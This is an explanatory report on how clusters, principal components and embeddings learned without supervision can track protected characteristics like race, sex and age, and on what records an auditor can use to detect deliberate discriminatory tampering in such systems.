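# Detecting discrimination on protected grounds in variables learned without supervision

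## What is a learned variable, and when does it raise a question of discrimination?

Banks, insurers and public agencies use machine learning to sort people, for instance to estimate who will repay a loan. People chose and named many of the variables in these systems, such as income or postcode. Others are learned variables, which a computer creates by finding a pattern in the data and using it to give each person a label or number, such as a cluster, a score or a position in an abstract space. Most learned variables come from unsupervised learning.

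In supervised learning, each case in the data comes with the right answer, called a label. A lender, for example, has records of past borrowers, each labelled repaid or defaulted. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, outlines how an algorithm takes labelled cases and returns a rule for new ones, typically a score with a cut-off. The lender can count the rule's mistakes by comparing its results with the labels.

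Unsupervised learning finds structure in data without known answers to predict, so researchers can't choose between results by counting errors and must use other criteria. In *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning*, Rathod, Chande and Nagda (2026) sorted 99,524 mortgage applicants from the Chicago area into groups by their finances. They tried every number of groups from two to eight and calculated a silhouette score for each result, which is higher when people are close to their own group and far from the next one. Two groups scored best, at 0.59, but the researchers thought two or three groups too coarse for their purpose and chose five, which scored 0.42.

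### From a table of customers to a learned variable

The table gives the monthly spending in euros of six invented bank customers, with one column for groceries and one for travel. Two standard methods add the two right-hand columns.

| Customer | Groceries | Travel | Cluster (k-means) | Score (PCA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 40 | 1 | 171 |
| B | 450 | 60 | 1 | 189 |
| C | 350 | 80 | 1 | 108 |
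| D | 150 | 300 | 2 | −189 |
| E | 200 | 260 | 2 | −126 |
| F | 250 | 340 | 2 | −154 |

K-means clustering sorts the rows into k groups, where the analyst chooses k beforehand. With k = 2, the algorithm starts from two provisional centres, say customer A (400, 40) and customer E (200, 260). It assigns every customer to the nearer centre, which puts A, B and C in one group and D, E and F in the other. It then moves each centre to the average of its members, (400, 60) and (200, 300), and assigns every customer again. No customer changes group, so the algorithm stops. With thousands of customers and dozens of columns, the same two steps repeat more often. The output is one new column of labels. The label "Cluster 1" means only that a customer is near that cluster's average, and if the marketing department later calls these customers "homebodies", it is guessing.

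Principal component analysis (PCA) produces scores instead of labels. It finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across customers. Customers in this table who spend more on groceries tend to spend less on travel, and the weighted sum is 0.655 × (groceries − 300) − 0.756 × (travel − 180), where 300 and 180 are the column averages. This first component captures about 95% of the variance in the table, and a second component captures the rest. A table with fifty columns would give up to fifty components, ordered from most variance to least, and analysts usually keep the first few.

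An embedding is a list of numbers that places similar customers close together. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the financial technology company Revolut produces embeddings. The team took 24 billion events, such as payments and taps in the app, from 26 million user records, hid a random part of the entries, and trained a neural network to fill the gaps. This training is called self-supervised because the hidden entries serve as the answers and no person labels anything, so this report counts it as unsupervised. To fill the gaps well, the network has to summarise each customer's history. That summary is the embedding, a list of 192 numbers per customer in the smallest version of the model. The team then fed embeddings to a simple model that predicts whether a customer will default within twelve months.

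None of the 192 numbers has a name or a unit, and lenders and payment companies can reuse them for purposes nobody had in mind during training. *CARTA* (Chandrahas, Munoz and Bellapu, 2026) compresses raw payment transactions into 16 numbers, which are then used both to detect fraud and for exploratory sorting into risk groups. *client2vec* (2018), a bank study, combined methods by running k-means on embeddings of clients' transactions. By its own measure, the resulting customer segments were about 62% less dispersed than segments based on sociodemographic variables. A bank that followed this result would drop the sociodemographic variables because transaction data worked better, whether or not it had considered fairness.

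### Protected grounds and proxies

A protected ground, or protected characteristic, is a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. The UK's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine, including race, sex, age, disability and sexual orientation. Protected grounds vary by country and sector. The table of statutes in *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, for example, lists receipt of public assistance as a protected ground under the US law for lenders.

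Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation, on a protected ground. *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (Council of the European Union, 2000) defines it this way for racial and ethnic origin. A decision-maker can seldom justify it under EU or UK law.

Indirect discrimination arises when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage. It is unlawful unless the decision-maker can show that the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

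US law has rough counterparts in "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact". The legal tests that determine which category a learned variable falls into differ between jurisdictions.

A cluster label is not itself a protected ground, so it raises a legal question only if it is a proxy, a variable that stands in for a protected characteristic. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) distinguishes two senses of the word. The claim that zip code is a proxy for race in lending concerns only how well zip code reveals race, which Tschantz calls capacity and which anyone can check with a map and a census. The claim that a credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race concerns whether zip code helps to cause the model's score, which Tschantz calls proxy use. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) had already combined the two in one definition, which covers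 a variable that is associated with the protected characteristic and has a causal influence on the outcome.

The distinction between capacity and use matters because many variables can predict a protected characteristic to some degree. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a set of face photographs. A modern algorithm could probably predict skin colour from them, but that does not mean every system trained on them puts people at a disadvantage by skin colour. Tschantz warns that auditors could go "proxy fishing" and allege proxy discrimination in many variables based on slight associations, and advises them to concentrate on variables with the most capacity or with other signs of proxy discrimination, such as use.

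The capacity to reveal a protected characteristic can also be hard to see, because several variables may reveal it together though none does so alone. Such a combination is a complex proxy. Weerts and colleagues imagine a boys' school that began to admit girls in a certain year. Attendance alone reveals little about a person's sex, since the school now has many female graduates, and age alone reveals little either. But everyone who attended the school and is above a certain age is a man. Unsupervised methods routinely combine columns, and nobody reviews the combinations one by one.

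Spending data can be used to predict gender. *LATTE* (Fadeev, Mollaev and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI laboratory of the Russian bank Sber, trained classifiers on embeddings of clients' card transactions and predicted gender with an AUC of 0.90. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The study used gender prediction to benchmark its embeddings, not to investigate discrimination. Its simplest baseline, a set of averages and counts from each client's transactions, already reached 0.877. Most of the information about gender was therefore in the spending records before any neural network processed them, and the embeddings preserved it.

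A learned variable raises a question of discrimination when it can encode a protected ground and a decision that burdens people depends on it. This is true even if nobody intended or noticed it.

### Why deleting the protected column does not settle the matter

The simplest precaution is to keep the protected characteristic out of the data. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner et al., 2017) formally defines this as fairness through unawareness, under which an algorithm is fair as long as it does not explicitly use protected attributes to make decisions. A system that clusters people on spending data already meets this definition, because a table of purchases has no column for race or religion.

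The other columns overlap with the missing one, and some of the overlaps are obvious. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, a paper about lending, Sharma (2026) names zip codes, surnames and occupations as seemingly neutral inputs that can carry the same information as the protected attribute. A compliance team can at least find these in a list of inputs and remove them, with some loss of accuracy.

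Weak correlations with a protected ground are harder to deal with because there are so many of them. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States when they wrote. One visit reveals almost nothing about whether a person is female, but a browsing history contains hundreds of such hints. Suppose that two groups of equal size differ on a feature by only a fifth of a standard deviation, and that the feature follows a bell curve in both. The best possible guess at a person's group from that feature is right 54% of the time. With n independent features like this, the accuracy is Φ(0.1 × √n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A hundred of them bring it to 84%, although none would look suspicious on its own. Real features are correlated with each other, so real accuracy grows more slowly.

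That argument comes from supervised learning, where a model trained without the protected column can rebuild it from the others because doing so helps to predict the label. Unsupervised methods have no label to predict, but they can still produce variables that track a characteristic withheld from them. In *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026) withheld characteristics such as age and income from World Values Survey answers and census income data, then used several unsupervised methods to arrange the people. With a self-organising map, a grid of reference points that adapts to the data, a withheld characteristic had a rank correlation of up to 0.85 with a single coordinate, where 1 would mean the identical order.

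PCA and four other common methods reached 0.44 at most in the same tests. Bingham and colleagues attribute PCA's lower figure to its ranking of components by variance, which can place a characteristic that is weakly present in many columns among the components the analyst discards. How much of a protected characteristic survives in a learned variable depends on the method as well as the data, so an auditor cannot assume either that it is present or that it is absent.

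The same thing happens with plain k-means on Chicago mortgage data. Rathod and colleagues clustered applicants by income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio, without using race. By their count, Black applicants made up 15.6% of the whole dataset, but 21% of the cluster with the heaviest debts and 3.5% of the most affluent one. Lenders had refused 79% of applicants in the heavily indebted cluster and 11% in the affluent one. The researchers formed these clusters afterwards and no lender used them to make decisions, so the figures show only that clusters learned without race can still correlate with it. A lender could set its terms by such clusters without ever using data on applicants' race.

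Leaving the protected attribute out of a model, an approach called unawareness, may well be sensible. In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) point out that many models can be about equally accurate on the same task while treating groups quite differently. In several datasets, including one case of assigning unemployed people to job training in a European country, they found that models without the protected attribute had smaller gaps between groups and nearly the same accuracy. They do not present omission as a guarantee of fairness, and their results concern supervised models for which the attribute was available to omit. Omitting the attribute also gives no information about what the remaining columns, or the clusters and scores built from them, reveal about it.

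### A lender with 10,000 customers

A hypothetical lender runs k-means on the spending records of its 10,000 customers. The records have no column for membership in a protected group, but 2,000 of the customers belong to one. One cluster holds 1,500 customers, 1,200 of whom belong to the group.

| | Protected group | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the cluster | 1,200 | 300 | 1,500 |
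| Outside the cluster | 800 | 7,700 | 8,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

All 10,000 customers apply for a loan. The lender refuses 30% of applicants in the cluster and 10% of those outside it. Within each of these sets, it refuses members of the protected group at the same rate as everyone else.

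## Why does human tampering rarely show in an unsupervised system?

At these rates the lender refuses 440 of the 2,000 customers in the protected group (22%) and 860 of the 8,000 others (just under 11%). A refused customer might suspect somebody at the lender of tampering, which means deliberately making a system disadvantage a protected group. In a supervised system, an investigator has a fair idea of where to look for tampering. Clustering removes some of those places, and in the rest a malicious choice can look exactly like a routine one.

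### Where someone could plant discrimination in a supervised system

One thing a person can tamper with is the target, the outcome that the system learns to predict. An employer who wants "good workers" has to choose how to measure that. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical data-entry firm that could measure the amount of data entered but measures hours at work instead. Hours may favour men because home life differs between men and women. A manager who wanted to hire fewer women could choose hours as the target without mentioning sex.

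People can also tamper with the labels. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a firm that deliberately hires its least productive minority applicants for a while, so that a system trained on their records will predict that minority workers perform badly. Even without tampering, labels can carry past prejudice. Barocas and Selbst gave an example in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), addressed to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law. If an employer has consistently turned down graduates of women's or historically Black colleges, a computer trained on those decisions may learn to do the same.

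Someone could also choose features to disadvantage a group. A firm might collect rankings of four-year colleges, which white students attend at higher rates, and nothing comparable for two-year colleges. Or a programmer could write a rule by hand, such as a line deep in the code that lowers the predicted productivity of every female applicant.

The lender's k-means run has no target or labels for anyone to rig, but somebody still chooses the features. Somebody could also add a written rule, most naturally after the clustering, when deciding how to treat each cluster. If the lender later trains a model to predict default from the cluster assignments, that model will have a target and labels that somebody could rig.

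### What people still choose

Clustering "cannot be fully automated", according to *Onset of a conceptual outline map* (2023), a guide to cluster analysis. The same data allow several defensible clusterings, and a person has to specify which kind the situation requires. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (Hennig, 2015) lists seven steps that require a decision, from choosing the people and variables to interpreting the result. The table covers the decisions that give a tamperer the most freedom.

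| Choice | How someone could misuse it | Possible trace |
|---|---|---|
| People and columns to include | Add a column because it marks out the group | Data requests, older versions of the dataset, messages about why the firm wanted the column |
| Scaling and weights | Enlarge a column that separates the group | A number in the preparation code, and the history of changes to it |
| Distance measure | Pick a formula that places the group's members close together | A setting in the code, other settings in test runs |
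| Number of clusters and starting centres | Repeat the run until one cluster isolates the group | Logs of discarded runs |
| Use of the result | Refuse or overcharge one cluster | A written policy, a line in the decision code, emails about it |

Human tampering rarely shows because honest work leaves most of the same traces. *Counterfactuals for Feature-Weighted Clustering* (2026) notes that the result of k-means depends strongly on the starting centres. Analysts therefore routinely run it many times and keep one solution, so a log with fifty discarded runs is normal.

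An auditor can't compare the lender's distance measure with the correct one either, because no correct one exists. Hennig argues that the measure has to depend on what the researchers mean by "similar". In one of Hennig's projects, the researchers grouped people by socio-economic position and used the logarithm of their savings, so that a doubling counts the same for rich and poor. Some people had no savings, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers first had to add a constant to everyone's savings.

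That constant mattered a great deal. If it is 1, the gap between no savings and $100 is as large as the gap between $100 and $10,200. If it is 50, the first gap is only as large as the gap between $100 and $400. Hennig warns that with a constant of 1, many methods will put people without savings in a cluster of their own, whatever their other characteristics. The project used 50. If a protected group more often had no savings, the choice of constant could determine whether its members were grouped together, and someone reading the code would see the number but not the reason for it.

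People can also tamper with the data itself. Chhabra, Singla and Mohapatra (2021) showed in *Fairness Degrading Adversarial Attacks Against Clustering Algorithms* that adding artificial records to a dataset can make the clusters much less balanced between protected groups. They warn that such an attack can be hard to detect when a few records are enough.

### How a change of unit regroups customers

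An example with four invented customers shows how little tampering is needed. Suppose that two of them, Q and S, belong to an immigrant community whose members often send money to relatives.

| Customer | Monthly income (€) | Transfers abroad per year |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2,000 | 0 |
| Q | 2,100 | 12 |
| R | 3,000 | 1 |
| S | 3,100 | 11 |

K-means uses straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. With income in euros, P and Q are √(100² + 12²) ≈ 101 apart, and P and R are √(1,000² + 1²) ≈ 1,000 apart. With k = 2, the best grouping is P with Q and R with S, which separates lower from higher earners.

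Now somebody enters income in thousands of euros, which changes no fact about any customer. The distance between P and Q becomes √(0.1² + 12²) ≈ 12, and that between P and R √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4. The best grouping is now P with R and Q with S, so one cluster consists of the two immigrant customers.

The usual remedy is standardisation, which rescales each column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *A Data-Mining Approach to Library User Segmentation* (2026) standardised survey answers because columns with a larger spread would otherwise have had more influence on the clusters. Standardisation removes the arbitrary effect of units, but giving every column the same spread is also a choice.

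For these four customers it makes two groupings almost equally good. K-means searches for the grouping with the smallest total squared distance from customers to their cluster centres. That total is 3.99 when the immigrant customers are isolated and 4.04 when customers are grouped by income. Multiplying the standardised income column by 1.01 reverses the order. Whoever sets that weight decides which grouping the lender gets, and the code looks the same whether the reason was prejudice or a sincere view of what matters in lending.

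### Masking and redlining

Masking, as Barocas and Selbst use the term, is the deliberate use of neutral criteria to hide a discriminatory purpose. For example, an employer could search its data for reliable but non-obvious proxies for a protected characteristic and base hiring on them. Barocas's *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination* discusses a similar case, where a firm guesses people's race from the music they listen to and denies them loans on that basis. Barocas argues that data mining is then a tool for people who already want to discriminate, not the source of their prejudice.

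An analyst using clustering could hide an intent to discriminate by producing fifty clusterings with different weights, comparing each with customers' ethnicity, and keeping the one that best isolates a minority. The analyst might then name that minority's cluster "low engagement". The final code would contain only the chosen weights. But the comparison would have required data on ethnicity or an estimate of it, so a database query or script might remain as evidence.

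Even that trace is ambiguous, because a compliance team checking for discrimination would run the same comparison. The auditor would have to find out whether the team then dropped the clustering that separated the groups most or adopted it. Messages between the people involved could settle the question. An analyst who already knew which shops or services a minority used could skip the comparison, which would leave less evidence.

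Redlining is older and easier to see. It originally meant denying services to residents of neighbourhoods that firms considered risky because of their racial or ethnic composition. *Algorithmic Advertising Discrimination* (Blass, 2019) describes an online version, in which Facebook advertisers could target people by race without naming it, by entering addresses in racially homogeneous areas and setting a small radius around each. Facebook agreed to stop this for housing, job and credit advertisements when it settled several lawsuits in 2019.

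Explicit redlining leaves a map, a list of postcodes or a radius in the campaign settings, and an auditor can compare any of these with census data. If an analyst instead gives k-means the customers' home coordinates and weights them heavily, the clusters will be neighbourhoods even though nobody drew a boundary. The auditor would then find two columns of coordinates and a weight, and would have to plot the clusters to see that they are neighbourhoods.

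### How rare is deliberate tampering?

Weerts and colleagues write that purposely selecting variables to disadvantage protected groups is probably rare, but they give no count. Barocas and Selbst likewise expect unintentional discrimination to be "far more common". They reason that most employment discrimination is already hard to prove, so a prejudiced employer would gain little from a complex and costly way of hiding it.

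This argument about incentives is weaker for clustering than for the hiring systems it originally addressed, because setting a weight to 1.01 takes no effort. Counting known cases wouldn't settle whether tampering is rare either, because the count would miss successful masking.

There is evidence that some employers exclude people on purpose. Blass reports that in 2019 the EEOC found reasonable cause to believe that several employers had broken the law by telling Facebook not to show their job advertisements to women or older users. Facebook at one time required every advertiser to choose between "Male", "Female" and "All". These employers left a clear trace because they used an explicit setting rather than a learned variable. The cases show that the motive exists, but not how often anyone has acted on it through a cluster or an embedding.

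How often people tamper is unknown, so "rarely" is safest as a description of how often investigators can expect to find evidence of it. Investigators also have to consider an innocent explanation. *Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale* (2026) points out that ordinary clustering can leave a group under-represented in some clusters without anyone intending it.

### What records can still prove

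Kleinberg and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove than it is when people decide. A manager who says he picked applicants because they seemed like "good workers" may be lying or may not know his real reason. A firm that uses a predictive algorithm has had to specify a target, candidate variables and training data, and it can store all three. The argument depends on rules that make firms keep these records and open them to inspection. Without such rules, they warn, detection could become even harder than it is now. They also limit the argument to algorithms that predict an outcome and say that other kinds need a separate analysis.

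In a supervised system, some of the best evidence of tampering concerns the target. Suppose a firm chose on-time attendance as its target to keep out a protected group, and now claims that attendance is what it values most. Years of performance reviews and promotions may contradict that claim, and Kleinberg and colleagues regard such a contradiction as the new "smoking gun". A lender that clusters its customers chooses no target, so it has made no claim about what it values. It can say that it was exploring the data, a common and legitimate reason to run a cluster analysis.

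They also propose a test for a rigged training procedure. An outsider takes the firm's target, variables and data, trains a new model and checks whether it predicts significantly better than the firm's. If it does, the firm may have trained its model badly on purpose. Only part of this test works for clustering. With the stored data, the settings and the starting centres, an outsider can repeat the lender's k-means run and see whether the labels match. This would reveal whether anyone had moved customers between clusters by hand. But the outsider can't show that the lender's clusters are less accurate than they should be, because there are no right answers to compare them with.

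Scores of cluster quality do little to reveal tampering, because analysts can have ordinary reasons to choose a number of groups other than the best-scoring one, as Rathod and colleagues did. If a lender did the same in order to discriminate, the choice alone would not reveal it.

The list of inputs remains just as useful as evidence, because it shows whether race or postcode was among the columns. An auditor can also run experiments, such as changing customer Q's transfers abroad from 12 to 0 to see whether Q changes cluster, or repeating the clustering with many reasonable weights and numbers of clusters. If the lender's version isolates the protected group far more than nearly all the other versions, somebody should have to explain the choice. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly suggest comparing firms' design choices with those of their industry, and they treat an outlier as suggestive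 evidence rather than proof.

An algorithm trained to predict a target, such as job performance, can also estimate how much of it an employer would lose by reducing a disparity. K-means has no target and doesn't predict repayment, so a lender that defends its clusters as good for business needs evidence from elsewhere.

### No trace, no intent, no responsibility

If an auditor reads all the lender's code, logs and emails and finds nothing suspicious, the auditor can conclude only that these records contain no trace of tampering. Someone may still have tampered, because people can delete logs, and nobody has to give a written reason for a weight.

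Even if there is no sign of tampering, someone at the lender may have had intent. An employee may have noticed that the cluster was mostly one ethnic group and welcomed it, without changing any settings. Other employees may have noticed and carried on, knowing about the pattern without having it as their purpose. Neither reaction would appear in the code.

People at the lender chose the columns, the scaling and the number of clusters, and decided to refuse applicants in one cluster more often than the rest. They can be held responsible for these choices even if they never thought about ethnicity. Legal systems differ on how much intent matters. Weerts and colleagues explain that direct discrimination in EU law does not require it.

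Barocas and Selbst give an example of such a choice. Evolv, a company that helped employers predict which workers would leave, found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. The company knew that distance could be highly correlated with race, because American neighbourhoods are segregated, so it removed the variable. Other companies kept using distance for the same purpose. The correlation was already in the data, so they didn't need to plant anything, but they still chose to use the variable.

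## How does a variable come to track a characteristic that nobody entered?

The distance between home and workplace tracks race because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated. Many learned variables track race, sex or age even when no single column is an obvious proxy, because the methods that produce them can combine many columns that each correlate weakly with the characteristic.

### How weak hints add up

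Suppose a shop's records have 25 yes/no columns, each showing whether a customer bought a particular product last year. Half the customers are women. Each woman had a 55% chance of buying each product, each man had a 45% chance, and purchases are independent within each sex. Someone who guesses a customer's sex from one product is right 55% of the time.

Women average 13.75 purchases in total and men 11.25, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 in both groups. The averages are therefore one standard deviation apart, compared with a fifth of one for a single product. Guessing "woman" for everyone with 13 or more purchases is right about 69% of the time. The gap between the groups grows in proportion to the number of products, n, while the random variation within each group grows only with √n, because chance purchases and chance omissions partly cancel. The average of the columns, which is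 the count divided by n, separates the sexes equally well.

A plain count works here because women were more likely to buy every product. If men preferred 12 of the 25, most of the differences would cancel out in the count. An unsupervised method can still find the right sign for each product without knowing anyone's sex, because sex affects how the columns correlate. Purchases of two products that women prefer are slightly positively correlated (0.01), while purchases of one that women prefer and one that men prefer are slightly negatively correlated.

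A weighted sum varies more when its parts rise and fall together, so in this example PCA gives weights of opposite signs to the products women prefer and the products men prefer. The resulting component has a variance of 0.31, compared with 0.25 for every other component. Its correlation with sex is 0.45, compared with 0.10 for each product, and would be 0.71 with 100 products. This result requires enough customers to distinguish such slight correlations from chance, and no stronger pattern in the data.

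K-means combines hints when it computes distances. If its two centres were the average woman and the average man, assigning each customer to the nearer centre would amount to the same weighted count, with the cut-off halfway between the two. The algorithm may settle on different centres if another pattern, such as income, divides customers more sharply.

In self-supervised training, an estimate of the characteristic can improve the network's predictions. Suppose a network must predict whether a customer bought a hidden product from data on the other 24, and women are again more likely than men to buy each product. If the customer bought 16 of the 24, the probability that the customer is a woman is 83%, so the best estimate of the probability that the customer bought the hidden product is 53.3% instead of 50%. The gain on one prediction is tiny, but it adds up over millions of predictions.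 In this example, the other purchases help only by indicating the customer's sex, so a network that predicts well must compute something equivalent to the probability that the customer is a woman.

Real columns carry some of the same information, which limits the effect. If every pair of products had a correlation of 0.1 within each sex, say because big spenders buy more of everything, a count of 25 products would separate the two sexes' averages by 0.54 standard deviations instead of 1. Adding more products could not raise the separation above 0.63.

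The amount of information the remaining columns hold about a protected characteristic varies a lot between datasets. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, trained classifiers to predict a protected characteristic from everything else in several well-known datasets. The AUC for ethnicity was 0.68 in employment data, 0.69 in records of criminal defendants and 0.98 in data on violent crime rates. The AUC was 0.79 for being over or under 25 in German credit data, and 0.93 for sex in a US income dataset. Because these classifiers were trained to predict the characteristic, their scores indicate how much a learned variable could pick up, not how much it does.

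### When PCA keeps the signal and when it loses it

In the shop example, sex was the only thing the columns had in common, so it dominated the first component. Real customers also differ in income, family size and much else, and Bingham and colleagues derive a formula for this case.

Let s be the withheld characteristic, for example age. Assume that s is a weighted sum of the columns plus noise that is unrelated to them. PCA replaces the columns with components c₁, c₂ and so on, which are uncorrelated with each other and have variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. The components contain the same information as the columns, so s is also a weighted sum of components:

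s = γ₁c₁ + γ₂c₂ + … + noise

The weight γᵢ measures alignment, meaning how closely the direction of component i matches the direction in which s changes. Because the components are uncorrelated, the covariance between s and cᵢ is γᵢλᵢ. Dividing it by the two standard deviations, √λᵢ and σ (that of s), gives the correlation:

ρᵢ = γᵢλᵢ / (√λᵢ × σ) = γᵢ√λᵢ / σ

A component therefore tracks age closely if it is well aligned with age, has a large variance, or both. PCA ranks components by λ alone. The following invented example has five components and σ = 1.

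| Component | Variance (λ) | Alignment (γ) | Correlation with age (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.57 |

The first two components account for 87.5% of the variance, so an analyst might well keep them and drop the other three. The components are uncorrelated, so their squared correlations with age add up, and the best combination of the first two has a correlation with age of √(0.16² + 0.20²), or about 0.25. The best combination of all five reaches 0.80. By dropping three components, the analyst accidentally discards most of the information about age. If the analyst keeps all five, the information remains, but an auditor who checks components one at a time will never see a correlation above 0.57.

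If the first component instead had an alignment of 0.25, then by the same formula it alone would have a correlation of 0.79 with age, and dropping the small components would not remove that correlation. Such a correlation is likely when a protected group differs from others in something that affects most columns, such as income. The components' variances also depend on the units and weights of the columns, so the choices that regrouped the four customers who sent money abroad can move a characteristic into or out of the components an analyst keeps.

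### The self-organising map study

Bingham and colleagues argue that a self-organising map doesn't lose weak signals in this way. The map is a square grid of reference points, called prototypes, each with a value for every column. The algorithm takes one record at a time, finds the nearest prototype, and moves both that prototype and that prototype's neighbours on the grid closer to the record. Each person then gets three coordinates. Two give the grid position of the nearest prototype, and the third gives the distance from the person's record to that prototype.

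The researchers trained one map for each of five countries on 22 World Values Survey questions about ethics and morals, withholding age. They also used US census records from 1994 and 1995, withholding age, income and capital gains. They removed columns without a clean numerical coding, columns that had a correlation above 0.3 with a withheld attribute, and records with missing values. This reduced the census file from 299,285 records and 40 columns to 27,024 records and 25 columns. Removing the strongest proxies made the test harder, and a careful compliance team might remove them too.

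The map was compared with PCA, autoencoders (neural networks that compress records and then reconstruct them), and UMAP, t-SNE and Isomap, which arrange records so that similar ones stay close. For these five methods, the comparison used first the single coordinate most correlated with the attribute, and then the best weighted combination of all coordinates. For the map, it used only the third coordinate, the distance. The last two columns of the table give rank correlations.

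| Data | Withheld attribute | Strongest correlation of any one column | Best result of the other methods | Distance on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Age | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Germany | Age | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Romania | Age | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| China | Age | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| United States | Age | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| US census | Age | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| US census | Income | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
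| US census | Capital gains | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The researchers also tried to order the age groups correctly from the map alone. They recovered every step from one age group to the next in Canada, Romania and Germany, 80% of the steps in the United States and 60% in China.

The coordinate behind the high correlations measures how badly the nearest prototype fits a person, so it reflects how atypical their answers are rather than what they are. One possible explanation is that older people more often condemn nearly everything on the list. Their answers would then be almost identical and lie close to a prototype, so the distance would fall with age. An analyst who uses a map to segment customers would normally use the grid position and ignore this distance, so the 0.85 does not estimate how closely ordinary segments would track age.

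The maps were also very large. The Canadian one had about 195,000 prototypes for 4,018 people, or almost 49 per person. A common rule of thumb suggests about 5√N prototypes, or around 320 here. Even the smallest variant tested on the Canadian data, which still reached 0.70, had about 19,000. With so many prototypes, nearly every set of answers can have its own, and the small distances that remain may depend on details of training, such as the order of the records. For the census map, the published size rule implies about 38 million parameters, but the paper lists 2 million.

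The formula for PCA doesn't explain the gap between the methods either. Twenty-two questions give at most 22 components, and keeping all of them loses nothing, so 0.44 is roughly the highest correlation with age that any weighted sum of the Canadian answers can reach. The researchers report that the number of dimensions changed the results by only about 2%. If PCA had been losing information about age by dropping small components, keeping more of them should have helped.

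That leaves a non-linear pattern or an artefact, and a simple check could help to tell them apart. On a finished map, two people with identical answers have identical distances. If the distance really ranks Canadians by age with a correlation of 0.85, the 22 answers contain enough information to do so, and a flexible supervised model trained to predict age from them should do about as well. If the model did much worse, the correlation would have to come from something other than the answers. A replication should also shuffle the records and measure distances for people who weren't in the training data.

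No independent team appears to have replicated or criticised the study in print. Its relevance to discrimination law is narrower than its title suggests, because income and capital gains, unlike age, are usually not protected grounds. The researchers note that race and gender would need different measures. The paper proves that such a correlation guarantees a disparity in some later output, but the proof assumes that the correlation exists.

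The other methods gave less dramatic, more believable results. In Canada, their best single coordinate correlated with age at 0.34, about the same as the strongest single question. Only a combination chosen using the age data reached 0.44. In this survey, standard unsupervised methods preserved information about age without concentrating it in one variable, so weak hints can add up but don't always do so in a coordinate that anyone would use.

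Ordinary clustering sometimes follows age much more closely. In *Fair Inference for Discrete Latent Variable Models*, Islam, Pan and Foulds (2022) sorted hospital patients into three clusters meant to represent short, medium and long stays. The inputs they name are medical, such as the number of drugs and laboratory tests, though they do not say that they left age out. In the most uneven cluster, patients from one age group were 16% as likely to appear as patients from another. The equivalent figure for sex was 77%. Older people tend to need more drugs and tests, so a cluster of patients who use many of both will include many older people, whichever algorithm produces it.

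### Race, sex and age in medical images

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that computers can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, which contains no data on spending or opinions. Radiologists had widely believed that nobody could do this. The researchers trained models on images labelled with patients' self-reported race and tested them on data from other sources. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

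The researchers then looked for the source of the signal. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65, while the image models exceeded 0.95. No single part of the image was responsible, and in most cases one ninth of an X-ray gave almost the same result as the whole. A combination of many features might explain part of the models' performance, but Gichoya and colleagues could not identify which ones.

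Those models were trained on race labels, so their results showed that the images contain the information, but not that an unsupervised system would keep it. Later studies tested this with probes, small models trained to predict a protected characteristic from a learned variable. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays and their written reports without disease labels. On 480 X-rays, a probe identified women with an AUC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94 and Black patients with 0.78. Three experienced radiologists did little better than chance at identifying race.

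Even a model trained on ordinary photographs produces embeddings that reveal a patient's sex, age and race. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (November 2026), Askari and Golnari applied the general-purpose image model DINOv2 to chest X-rays of 15,000 patients. Probes on its embeddings reached an AUC of 0.98 for sex, 0.85 for age and 0.76 for race. RAD-DINO, a similar model for radiology, scored slightly higher on all three, but its training data included X-rays from the same dataset. Askari and Golnari also erased most of the information in RAD-DINO's embeddings that a linear probe could use. A small neural network still recovered sex with an AUC of 0.994, so the information was not confined to one direction in the embedding.

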